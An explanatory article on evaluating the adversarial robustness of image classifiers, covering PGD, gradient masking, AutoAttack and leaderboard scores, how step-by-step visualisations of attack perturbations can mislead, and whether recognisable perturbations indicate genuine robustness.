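# Visualising adversarial attacks step by step to test whether robustness is genuine

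## Gradient attacks and the two ways a robustness test can mislead

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such images since 2013, and they test a defence by attacking it. They search for an alteration to each test image that produces a wrong label, and count the images for which they find none.

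A search can find nothing either because no harmful alteration exists, in which case the model is robust, or because the search missed one. Visualising an attack step by step is a way to tell these cases apart. Along with the final count, a researcher looks at the altered images, how they changed from one step to the next, and whether the model's error grew along the way.

### Adversarial examples, the budget and robust accuracy

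A neural network classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose it labels an image $x$ correctly as class $y$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) sets three conditions for another image $z$ to be an adversarial example for $x$: the classifier gives $z$ a label other than $y$, the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and $z$ is a legal image, with every pixel value inside the normal range. The difference $z - x$ is called the perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ is called the budget.

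Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Image files commonly store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attack raise or lower every value at once by up to eight levels. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, and small coordinated changes to all of them add up.

The budget is a proxy for whether a human would still give the altered picture its old label, which nobody can check by hand for thousands of images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the $\ell_\infty$ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures to future work.

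Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Images the model got wrong before the attack normally count as errors too, so robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy, the share it labels correctly without an attack.

### Projected gradient descent

Trying every allowed perturbation is hopeless, so most attacks follow the gradient. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a single update:

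$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $y$ is the correct label. The model's parameters, $\theta$, stay fixed. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry (+1, −1 or 0), and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, so $x+S$ is the set of images the attack may reach. The projection $\Pi$ moves any image outside this set to the nearest point inside it.

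For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within the budget of its original value. Take a pixel value of 100, a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step takes it to 110, and the projection clips it back to 108. The images, losses and gradients from the first step to the last make up the attack path. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, which uses the first gradient to change each pixel by the full budget.

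This is an untargeted attack, because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong class $y'$, so it replaces $y$ with $y'$ and steps down the loss instead of up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because getting a model to label a German shepherd as a Doberman shows little. Targeted attacks are harder for the attacker, so a defender proves more by surviving untargeted ones. With a target, anyone inspecting the images also knows to look for recognisable features of that class in the perturbation.

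One reason to trust PGD to find an adversarial example, if one exists, is an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that an isolated point with much higher loss might exist. The evidence is good for the networks they studied, both ordinary and adversarially trained, but weak for a model with an unusual component added.

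Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss under attack. Their model for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Later attacks have lowered that accuracy only slightly.

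### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks depend on the gradient pointing towards adversarial examples. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) illustrates the difference between masking and real robustness with a point near a decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the model's label changes. In a fragile model, the boundary is close and the gradient points towards it. Real robustness moves the boundary further away, whereas masking leaves it in place and turns the gradient away from it.

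Athalye and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The gradient can be "shattered", meaning that some part of the model has no usable derivative. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying. Values of 100 and 101 both round to 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But moving the value from 100 to 108, which an eight-level budget allows, changes the rounded value to 112. The attacker can get around the zero gradient by rounding as usual when computing the model's output, but treating the rounding step as if it left the values unchanged when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

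Random gradients arise when the model contains chance. If a classifier shifts the image by a few random pixels before reading it, a gradient computed under one shift may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) gets round this by averaging. For a random transformation $t$ and classifier $f$,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

so the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it by sampling several shifts at every step.

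Gradients can vanish even in a model with no unusual components, if its logits are far apart. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 110 logits. The other class then has a probability of about $e^{-110}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also exactly zero. Dividing both logits by 100 leaves the model's decision on every image unchanged, but it raises the other class's probability to about 0.25 and makes the gradient nonzero again. Croce and Hein ran this experiment on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Gradients can also vanish, or explode, when a defence feeds its output back through itself many times.

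Masking used to be common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, all within the budgets the defences' designers had set.

### Stronger attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, often using BPDA or EoT. Evaluators can easily fail to adapt an attack without realising it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) cite a defence based on JPEG compression whose evaluators removed the compression step before computing the attack, and so optimised against a different model from the one they were defending. Pintor and colleagues also note that 13 defences published after the field had agreed on testing guidelines still turned out to have inflated scores.

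A transfer attack is computed on one model and then applied to another. It doesn't need the target model's gradients, so masking them cannot stop it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack may fail just because the two models are too different.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Croce and Hein built it because they traced many PGD failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Two of its attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps. When progress stalls, they halve the step size and restart from the best image so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by ten. The third attack, FAB, is a different gradient attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image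 only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They call AutoAttack a minimal test, which seems right.

A small demonstration in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows the effect on one respectable model. Before any attack, it labelled 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Plain PGD at 8/255 left 29 correct, or 58%. On the same model, AutoAttack's two PGD variants reduced that to 27 and then 26, or 52%.

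### What a plausible score looks like in 2026

RobustBench is the public leaderboard for this kind of test. It scores models with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score when someone finds a better attack. Croce and colleagues accept only models that have non-zero gradients in general, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop, restrictions that closely match the forms of masking. Its newest models date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the AutoAttack scores of all the robust models listed, and those averages appear below beside the best scores.

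| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary model | Average robust model | Best robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0% | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0% | 46.69% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the CIFAR-10 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they trained a large network with 300 million extra synthetic images. RobustBench's best score at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is only 42.66%. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters. So a claim of 55% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is unremarkable, but a claim of 85% is reason to doubt the attack used to measure it.

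These numbers can vary by a few points even when nothing is wrong. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests four robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images, using both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255. The strongest, a Swin-L, scored 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The weakest, a ResNet-101, scored 46.5% and 42.2%. Croce and colleagues list the same Swin-L at 59.56%, so the choice of test images may matter as much as the choice of attack.

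### Weak attacks and invalid attacks

A weak attack makes a fragile model look robust. Gomes trained a CIFAR-10 model on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. The model classified 71% of clean images correctly and 77% of images under a one-step attack at 8/255, so the attack raised its accuracy. Under PGD and AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0%. The 77% is easy to recognise as misleading, because a one-step attack should never beat a many-step one, but other misleading results are more plausible. In the same tests, a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD but 39% under AutoAttack.

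AutoAttack can also be too weak. One entry on RobustBench adds a neural differential equation to an existing model that scores 66.56%. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost five points, but attacks computed on the original model and transferred to the combination lowered its score to 64.20%, below the original model's. Similarly, adding the MeanSparse filter to the record-holding CIFAR-10 model gave 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack with BPDA, compared with 73.71% for the model without the filter. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores and names the filtered model as the most robust of all.

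An invalid attack, by contrast, makes a model look weaker than it is. It can be invalid because it exceeds the perturbation budget. Without projection, forty PGD steps of two levels each can move a pixel value 80 levels from its original value. Athalye and colleagues observe that exceeding the agreed limit often makes it easy to find adversarial examples whose perturbations are still imperceptible, so the change has to be measured. AutoAttack prints the largest change, which was 0.03137, or 8/255, in the 50-image demonstration.

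A robustness test can also mislead when the attack changes the true class. If an attack turns a picture of a cat into what people would call a picture of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct but is still marked wrong. With a large enough budget, this is certain to happen. Gomes points out that an unlimited attack can set every pixel to mid-grey, which leaves nothing to classify. Finding out how often the true class changes at 8/255 requires people to look at the images.

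Robust accuracy reveals neither error because it only counts the images still classified correctly after an attack. That count includes images the attack failed to change only because the gradient was zero, and it leaves out images that were misclassified because of a perturbation the test does not allow. If every perturbation is valid, the figure is an upper bound on true robustness, but with invalid perturbations true robustness could also be higher. Both errors can occur in one test and partly cancel, leaving a plausible figure.

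Only a proof can set a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers proved that no perturbation within the budget can push it below 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The top model on the leaderboard keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack but has no such proof.

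## What an image looks like as an attack proceeds

People can rarely see a perturbation of 8/255, so every picture of one has been processed in some way, which can create patterns as well as reveal them. The picture also depends on how the attack builds the perturbation, and the same model can yield either noise or a recognisable object.

### Making the pictures

PGD computes a new image at every step and normally keeps only the last. To visualise the attack, a researcher saves the image, the loss and the model's label at each step. The image where the label first changes is worth keeping because it often comes early. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD with a budget of 4/255 needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. They also point out that three popular attack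 libraries do not check for success during the attack, so it continues to its last step and the final image may come well after the first error.

At ordinary budgets the saved images all look alike, so researchers also display the perturbation by itself. Its values can be negative, which a screen cannot show. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples, multiplied the difference between the two images by ten, added 128 and cut off anything outside the range 0 to 255. In general, with pixel values in levels and a magnification of $k$, the displayed value is

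$$d = \mathrm{clamp}\big(128 + k\,(x^{t} - x),\ 0,\ 255\big).$$

Mid-grey then means no change, a brighter pixel means the attack raised the value, and a darker one means the attack lowered it. With $k = 15$, changes of −8 and +8 levels appear as 8 and 248, almost the full range from black to white. In another figure Szegedy and colleagues magnified the absolute difference instead, which shows where pixels changed but not whether they became brighter or darker.

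Magnifying a perturbation can make it look more meaningful than it is at its real size. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows handwritten digits with the perturbation added at ten times its strength. A 2 loses its bottom right corner and becomes a 7, a 3 becomes an 8, and a 6 becomes a 5. At the real strength, the digits look unchanged at first glance.

The magnification also has to be the same for every frame and every model. Plotting software often stretches each picture separately, making its lowest value black and its highest white. Suppose one perturbation changes a row of four pixels by (+8, +8, −8, −8) levels and another changes it by (+0.02, +0.02, −0.02, −0.02). Stretched separately, both appear as a sharp edge between two white pixels and two black ones. With $k = 15$ for both, the first still shows an edge, but the second is plain grey.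 Separate stretching magnifies the second more than 6,000 times, even though it might be only rounding error.

Pictures of gradients can hide how small the gradients are. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displays gradients for photographs by clipping values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. This brings out any pattern but discards the gradient's size, which would reveal vanishing gradients. A model with gradients of a billionth can produce as vivid a picture as a model with gradients of ordinary size, and readers can't tell the two apart unless the researcher prints the size alongside.

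Clipping, which keeps pixel values within the legal range, can add structure to a perturbation. An attack can therefore only darken a white pixel and only brighten a black one. If an attack adds +8 or −8 levels to each pixel at random, clipping removes every +8 on white pixels and every −8 on black ones. The average change is then −4 on white pixels and +4 on black ones, so the noise contains a faint negative of the photograph. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged many perturbations of one image and inverted the result for display. With clipping, the perturbation of a lemon had brighter colours and looked more like the photograph, so they left clipping out of their experiments.

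Each frame should also show the perturbation's size, at least as the largest change to any pixel value. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) observes that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget, but this depends on the step size. In the experiments in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), PGD never reached the limit with some standard step sizes, and the effective budget was much smaller than the stated one. A label such as "3 of 8 levels" makes this shortfall obvious, whereas the picture alone may not.

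### A four-pixel example

Consider a grey image of four pixels and a linear classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog". It computes the score

$$s = 0.03x_1 - 0.02x_2 + 0.01x_3 - 0.04x_4 + 7.9$$

and answers "cat" if $s$ is positive. The image (100, 150, 60, 200) is a cat, and its score is 0.5. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, and its gradient at pixel $i$, whose weight is $w_i$, is $-w_i/(1 + e^{s})$. The sign of the gradient is therefore always the opposite of the weight's sign. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, PGD lowers the first and third pixels by two levels at every step and raises the other two.

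| Step | Pixel values | Perturbation (levels) | Displayed with $k = 15$ | Score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 150, 60, 200 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 128, 128, 128, 128 | 0.5 | 0.47 | cat |
| 1 | 98, 152, 58, 202 | −2, +2, −2, +2 | 98, 158, 98, 158 | 0.3 | 0.55 | cat |
| 2 | 96, 154, 56, 204 | −4, +4, −4, +4 | 68, 188, 68, 188 | 0.1 | 0.64 | cat |
| 3 | 94, 156, 54, 206 | −6, +6, −6, +6 | 38, 218, 38, 218 | −0.1 | 0.74 | dog |
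| 4 | 92, 158, 52, 208 | −8, +8, −8, +8 | 8, 248, 8, 248 | −0.3 | 0.85 | dog |
| 5 | 92, 158, 52, 208 | −8, +8, −8, +8 | 8, 248, 8, 248 | −0.3 | 0.85 | dog |

The label changes at the third step, and every pixel reaches its limit at the fourth. The projection then undoes every further step, so the later frames are identical and the loss stays at 0.85. This is the right outcome for this classifier because no allowed image has a higher loss.

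In a neural network the gradient depends on the image, so its sign can change as the attack proceeds. If it flips at the third pixel after step 4, that pixel moves from −8 to −6 while the other three stay where they are. Once the pixels have reached their limits, the frames change only where the gradient changes sign. Doldo and colleagues found that when an image resists the attack, PGD often ends up in a cycle, commonly alternating between two points on the edge of the budget. In one such run on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive sign patterns settled near 0.7 (1 would mean no change), so about 15% of the pixel values reversed direction at every step while the rest stayed at their limits.

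Attacks often use a step size of a quarter of the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD paths, uses the same ratio but starts each run from a random point within the budget, so the first frame already contains noise. A pixel that starts eight levels above its original value and has to end eight levels below it also needs eight steps, instead of the four it would need from its original value.

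The example also suggests why these pictures look grainy. The fourth pixel has four times the weight of the third, yet both move by eight levels, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In a photograph, PGD would likewise change an unimportant patch of sky as much as the object itself. An attack that used the gradient itself would have moved the fourth pixel four times as far as the third. The number of steps also affects the texture. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), perturbations from iterative attacks look finer than those from a one-step attack with the same budget, and they do not always end at the limit.

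### Ordinary and adversarially trained models

To compare models by eye, researchers usually raise the budget far above the one used in a robustness test. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on both robust and ordinary models with a budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 64/255 on a simplified version of ImageNet. They had trained the robust models with budgets of only 4/255 and about 1/255, respectively.

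When the ordinary models were attacked, the resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals. Images from attacks on the adversarially trained models took on features of another class, often so clearly that a person might think they belonged to that class. A perturbation is called perceptually aligned when people can recognise features of the class the attack aims at.

Others have found the same contrast. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that a targeted attack on an ordinary network produces a grainy version of the original image, while one on an adversarially trained network produces an image that closely resembles the target class. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), an untargeted attack at 32/255 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model adds what looks like random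 noise to the image. On adversarially trained models, the attacked images often resemble other classes, even when the training budget was too small to make the models very robust.

Tsipras and colleagues took their pictures as evidence against gradient masking. If following the gradient eventually produces an image of another class, the gradient points in a meaningful direction, and the model's robustness is less likely to come from useless gradients. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the gradient's direction at budgets far above the tested one, where, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, perturbations can change an image's true class. A picture of a convincing new object at 64/255 therefore doesn't establish whether PGD missed an adversarial example at 4/255.

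They also published sequences in which one class turns smoothly into another. Although these sequences look like attack paths, their intermediate images are blends of the original and final images in varying proportions. A blend of any two images changes smoothly, even if the attack between them was erratic, so only frames saved during the attack show its path.

### The multi-resolution model

The most striking pictures come from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which introduced a classifier that takes several shrunken, shifted and noisy copies of an image as input together. Stronger attacks later broke this defence. To make the pictures, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran a targeted attack on a version trained on CIFAR-100, taking 400 steps using the raw gradient rather than its sign.

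Some runs started from a real image and allowed changes of up to 128/255. An attack on a pear with the target "apple" added an edge down the middle of the fruit, so that it looked like two apples. With the target "mountain", the attack outlined a peak with a dark contour and turned the white of a cloud into snow on it. An elephant turned green and spiky as the attack changed it into a dinosaur. In a separate test with AutoAttack at 64/255, parts of a bicycle's frame became the body of a snake.

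A budget of 128/255 hardly constrains the attack, which could have erased the pear and drawn an apple from scratch. Surprisingly, it reused much of the original image.

Other runs started with every pixel at mid-grey (128, 128, 128). Fort and Lakshminarayanan published four images from these runs for each of the 100 classes, to show that they had not picked the best ones. Most papers in this literature show only a handful of perturbation pictures, so a set covering every class is much better evidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the images as easily recognisable, but they did not report a test with human viewers.

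They then ran the grey-start attack on two more models, an ordinary ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained model that had held the CIFAR-100 record on RobustBench. They gave each resulting image to all three models. The published comparison covers two target classes, "apple" and "girl".

| Model under attack | Appearance of the image | Models that gave it the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution | Recognisable object | All three for "apple"; for "girl", the multi-resolution and ordinary models, while the adversarially trained one answered "woman" |
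| Adversarially trained | Suggestive patterns | Only the model under attack |
| Ordinary | Noise | Only the model under attack |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that the other two models' images "convince only themselves". Testing images on models that had no part in making them is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the viewer's taste. But the check covered only two classes, and the ranking is odd if recognisability measures robustness, because the adversarially trained model had the best established record of robustness of the three, yet its images were less recognisable than the multi-resolution model's.

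Fort and Lakshminarayanan base these experiments on what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if the attacks on it "typically look human-interpretable". Tsipras and colleagues had started with robust models and found recognisable images. The hypothesis goes in the other direction, from the images to robustness, which is the inference someone inspecting an attack would like to make. It does not specify which attack should produce the images, and other experiments in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper suggest that the choice of attack matters a great deal.

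### How the attack changes the picture

Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary, undefended classifiers that other groups had trained on ImageNet. They changed the attack in three ways. At every step, they shifted the image at random by up to five pixels and added strong random noise. They also built the perturbation by adding together pictures of every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224, each enlarged to full size, and adjusted all the pictures together. After 50 steps of attacking seven classifiers at once, the images looked like their target classes. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced identified all eight images they were shown.

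Attacks on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, showed the separate effects of adding random noise, random shifts and multiple resolutions. The text described a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge. An ordinary full-resolution perturbation produced an image that looked like pure noise. Adding random noise during the attack gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings. Using all the resolutions as well produced a fully recognisable scene.

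Some algebra helps explain why the resolutions make a difference. Write the perturbation as

$$\delta = \sum_{r} U_r P_r,$$

where $P_r$ is a picture of $r \times r$ pixels and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the full image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $P_r$ is $U_r^{\top} g$, which adds up $g$ over the area that each coarse pixel covers. One step of size $\eta$ on every $P_r$ therefore changes the image by

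$$\Delta\delta = \eta \sum_{r} U_r U_r^{\top} g.$$

In a row of four pixels where $g$ is (5, −3, 4, −2), an ordinary attack brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the others, which makes fine stripes. Suppose we add a layer of two coarse pixels and a layer of one, where each coarse pixel copies its value to the pixels it covers. The two-pixel layer adds 2 everywhere, because 5 − 3 and 4 − 2 both equal 2. The one-pixel layer adds the total, 4. The combined change is (11, 3, 10, 4), so all four pixels get brighter, and the stripes remain only as differences in how much each one brightens. This happens because every layer contributes to broad shapes, but only the finest layers contribute to fine detail.

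The extra layers change which of the many high-scoring images the attack reaches first. They do not make any new image possible, since the full-resolution layer can already express every perturbation. Random shifts work similarly to EoT, in that averaging over them cancels patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this result as support for using several resolutions in a classifier, but it is a confound for anyone judging a model by its pictures. Their classifier shrinks and shifts its input and adds noise to it, so even a plain gradient attack passes through operations much like the three changes above. One pixel of its 4×4 copy covers an 8×8 block of the original 32×32 image, so a gradient through that copy favours broad changes. Some of the difference between its pictures and those of the ordinary ResNet-152 may therefore come from this preprocessing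 rather than from what the network learned. The three-model comparison cannot separate these two causes, because it did not include an attack with shifts, noise and several resolutions on the other two models.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed the modified attack into a method for generating images. It computes the image as

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} U_r P_r\Big),$$

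where the tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. They ran 100 gradient steps against three CLIP models, with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, and got recognisable volcanoes, street scenes and national flags. No model had any training in generating images.

As in photographs, the power at each spatial frequency $f$ in Fort and Whitaker's images falls off roughly as $1/f^2$, so coarse structure dominates. In their comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave typical adversarial noise. Using random changes and multiple models imposed some structure, but only the version with all the resolutions looked natural. Some CLIP models made poor generators for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the resolutions work so well.

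They suggest that a model's ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for its robustness. However, they also note that small, targeted pixel changes easily fool CLIP. This is evidence against a simple version of the idea, since a model can produce a convincing volcano under one attack and still be fragile under another.

Recognisable shapes can also emerge from ordinary models that don't use multiple resolutions. Menn and colleagues ran an iterative attack at about 5/255 on 270 ImageNet classifiers, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. Menn and colleagues did not test people on single-model perturbations, but a classifier labelled 5.5% of those correctly, compared with 56%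 of the averaged ones.

These shapes are mostly negatives of the object in the photograph, because an untargeted attack lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. The perturbation of a shark photograph shows the shark's outline, which is not perceptually aligned with any new class. Targeted attacks did add features of the new class, though more subtly. In an attack meant to turn a hen into a cock, the bird's crest became larger and redder.

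Averaging over photographs also produces visible patterns. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues searched for one perturbation that would give many different images the same target label. On an ordinary VGG-16 network with the target "nail", nail-like patterns emerged over successive steps, and a filter that concentrated on the regions most active in the network then sharpened them. In a longer version of the work, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues argue that a perturbation for a single photograph reflects that photograph's peculiarities and reveals little about the model in general. They attribute the visible patterns partly to projection. Each time the attack pulls the perturbation back within its size limit, the features that most strongly push the model towards the target label become stronger relative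 to the rest.

An ordinary model's perturbations may still contain recognisable features even if they look like noise under plain PGD, and a clear picture from a defended model may be due in large part to the attack. A fair comparison uses the same attack, budget and display scale on every model, and includes an undefended model as a control. If adding shifts, noise and extra resolutions to the attack makes the control's images just as recognisable as the defended model's, the pictures are not evidence that the defended model is more robust.

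## Whether recognisable perturbations imply robustness

Robust models often have recognisable perturbations, but a model with recognisable perturbations isn't necessarily robust. There is good evidence that robust training produces recognisable perturbations. The evidence for the converse, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, is mixed and includes counterexamples.

### Why robust training removes noise from perturbations

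A linear classifier shows how the two properties are connected. Call the two classes $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The margin, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by the sum of $y w_i \delta_i$ over all pixels. The attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, and the most harmful choice is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon |w_i|$. Adding these up gives the worst-case margin:

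$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b\big) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the four-pixel example above, the absolute weights add up to 0.1, so a budget of eight levels lowers the score by 0.8. The score started at 0.5 and PGD took it to −0.3, exactly the worst case.

Every weight therefore has a cost, and a pixel has to be predictive enough to justify it. If the two classes are equally common, $b$ drops out of the average worst-case margin. A pixel whose weight has the right sign then contributes

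$$|w_i|\,\big(|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The expectation is half the difference between the pixel's average values in the two classes. With a budget of eight levels, giving weight to a pixel raises the average worst-case margin only if those averages differ by more than 16 levels. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so it can use thousands of pixels that each carry a little information.

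Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show how much this matters. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label $y$ 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is weak, with random noise of standard deviation 1 around a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. An attack with a budget of 0.08 can move every weak feature's mean from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, which makes the average wrong more than 99.99% of the time but barely changes the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this dataset has at most 19% robust accuracy against such an attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features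 no weight, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

The same threshold appeared in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on barely predictive pixels, while adversarial training used only the strongly predictive ones. Ordinary training on just the most predictive pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training did.

A linear classifier's gradient is proportional to its weights, so a pixel with no weight stays mid-grey in a picture of the perturbation. Robust training removes the weight on weakly predictive pixels, so their speckle disappears from the picture and the regions where the classes differ most remain.

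However, the threshold depends on how predictive a pixel is, and a predictive pixel may mean nothing to a person. If every photograph of a truck had a bright watermark in one corner, robust training would keep the watermark as a feature, and an attack targeting "truck" would draw it.

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible image features, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. The networks they compared differed greatly in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 kept 57.79% accuracy under attack at that budget, compared with 0.08% for the ordinary one.

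### Robust models without adversarial training

Recognisable perturbations might have been a side effect of adversarial training in particular. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + u)\big].$$

Smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the two most likely classes have smoothed probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no perturbation smaller than

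$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, and size means the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In practice, the defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

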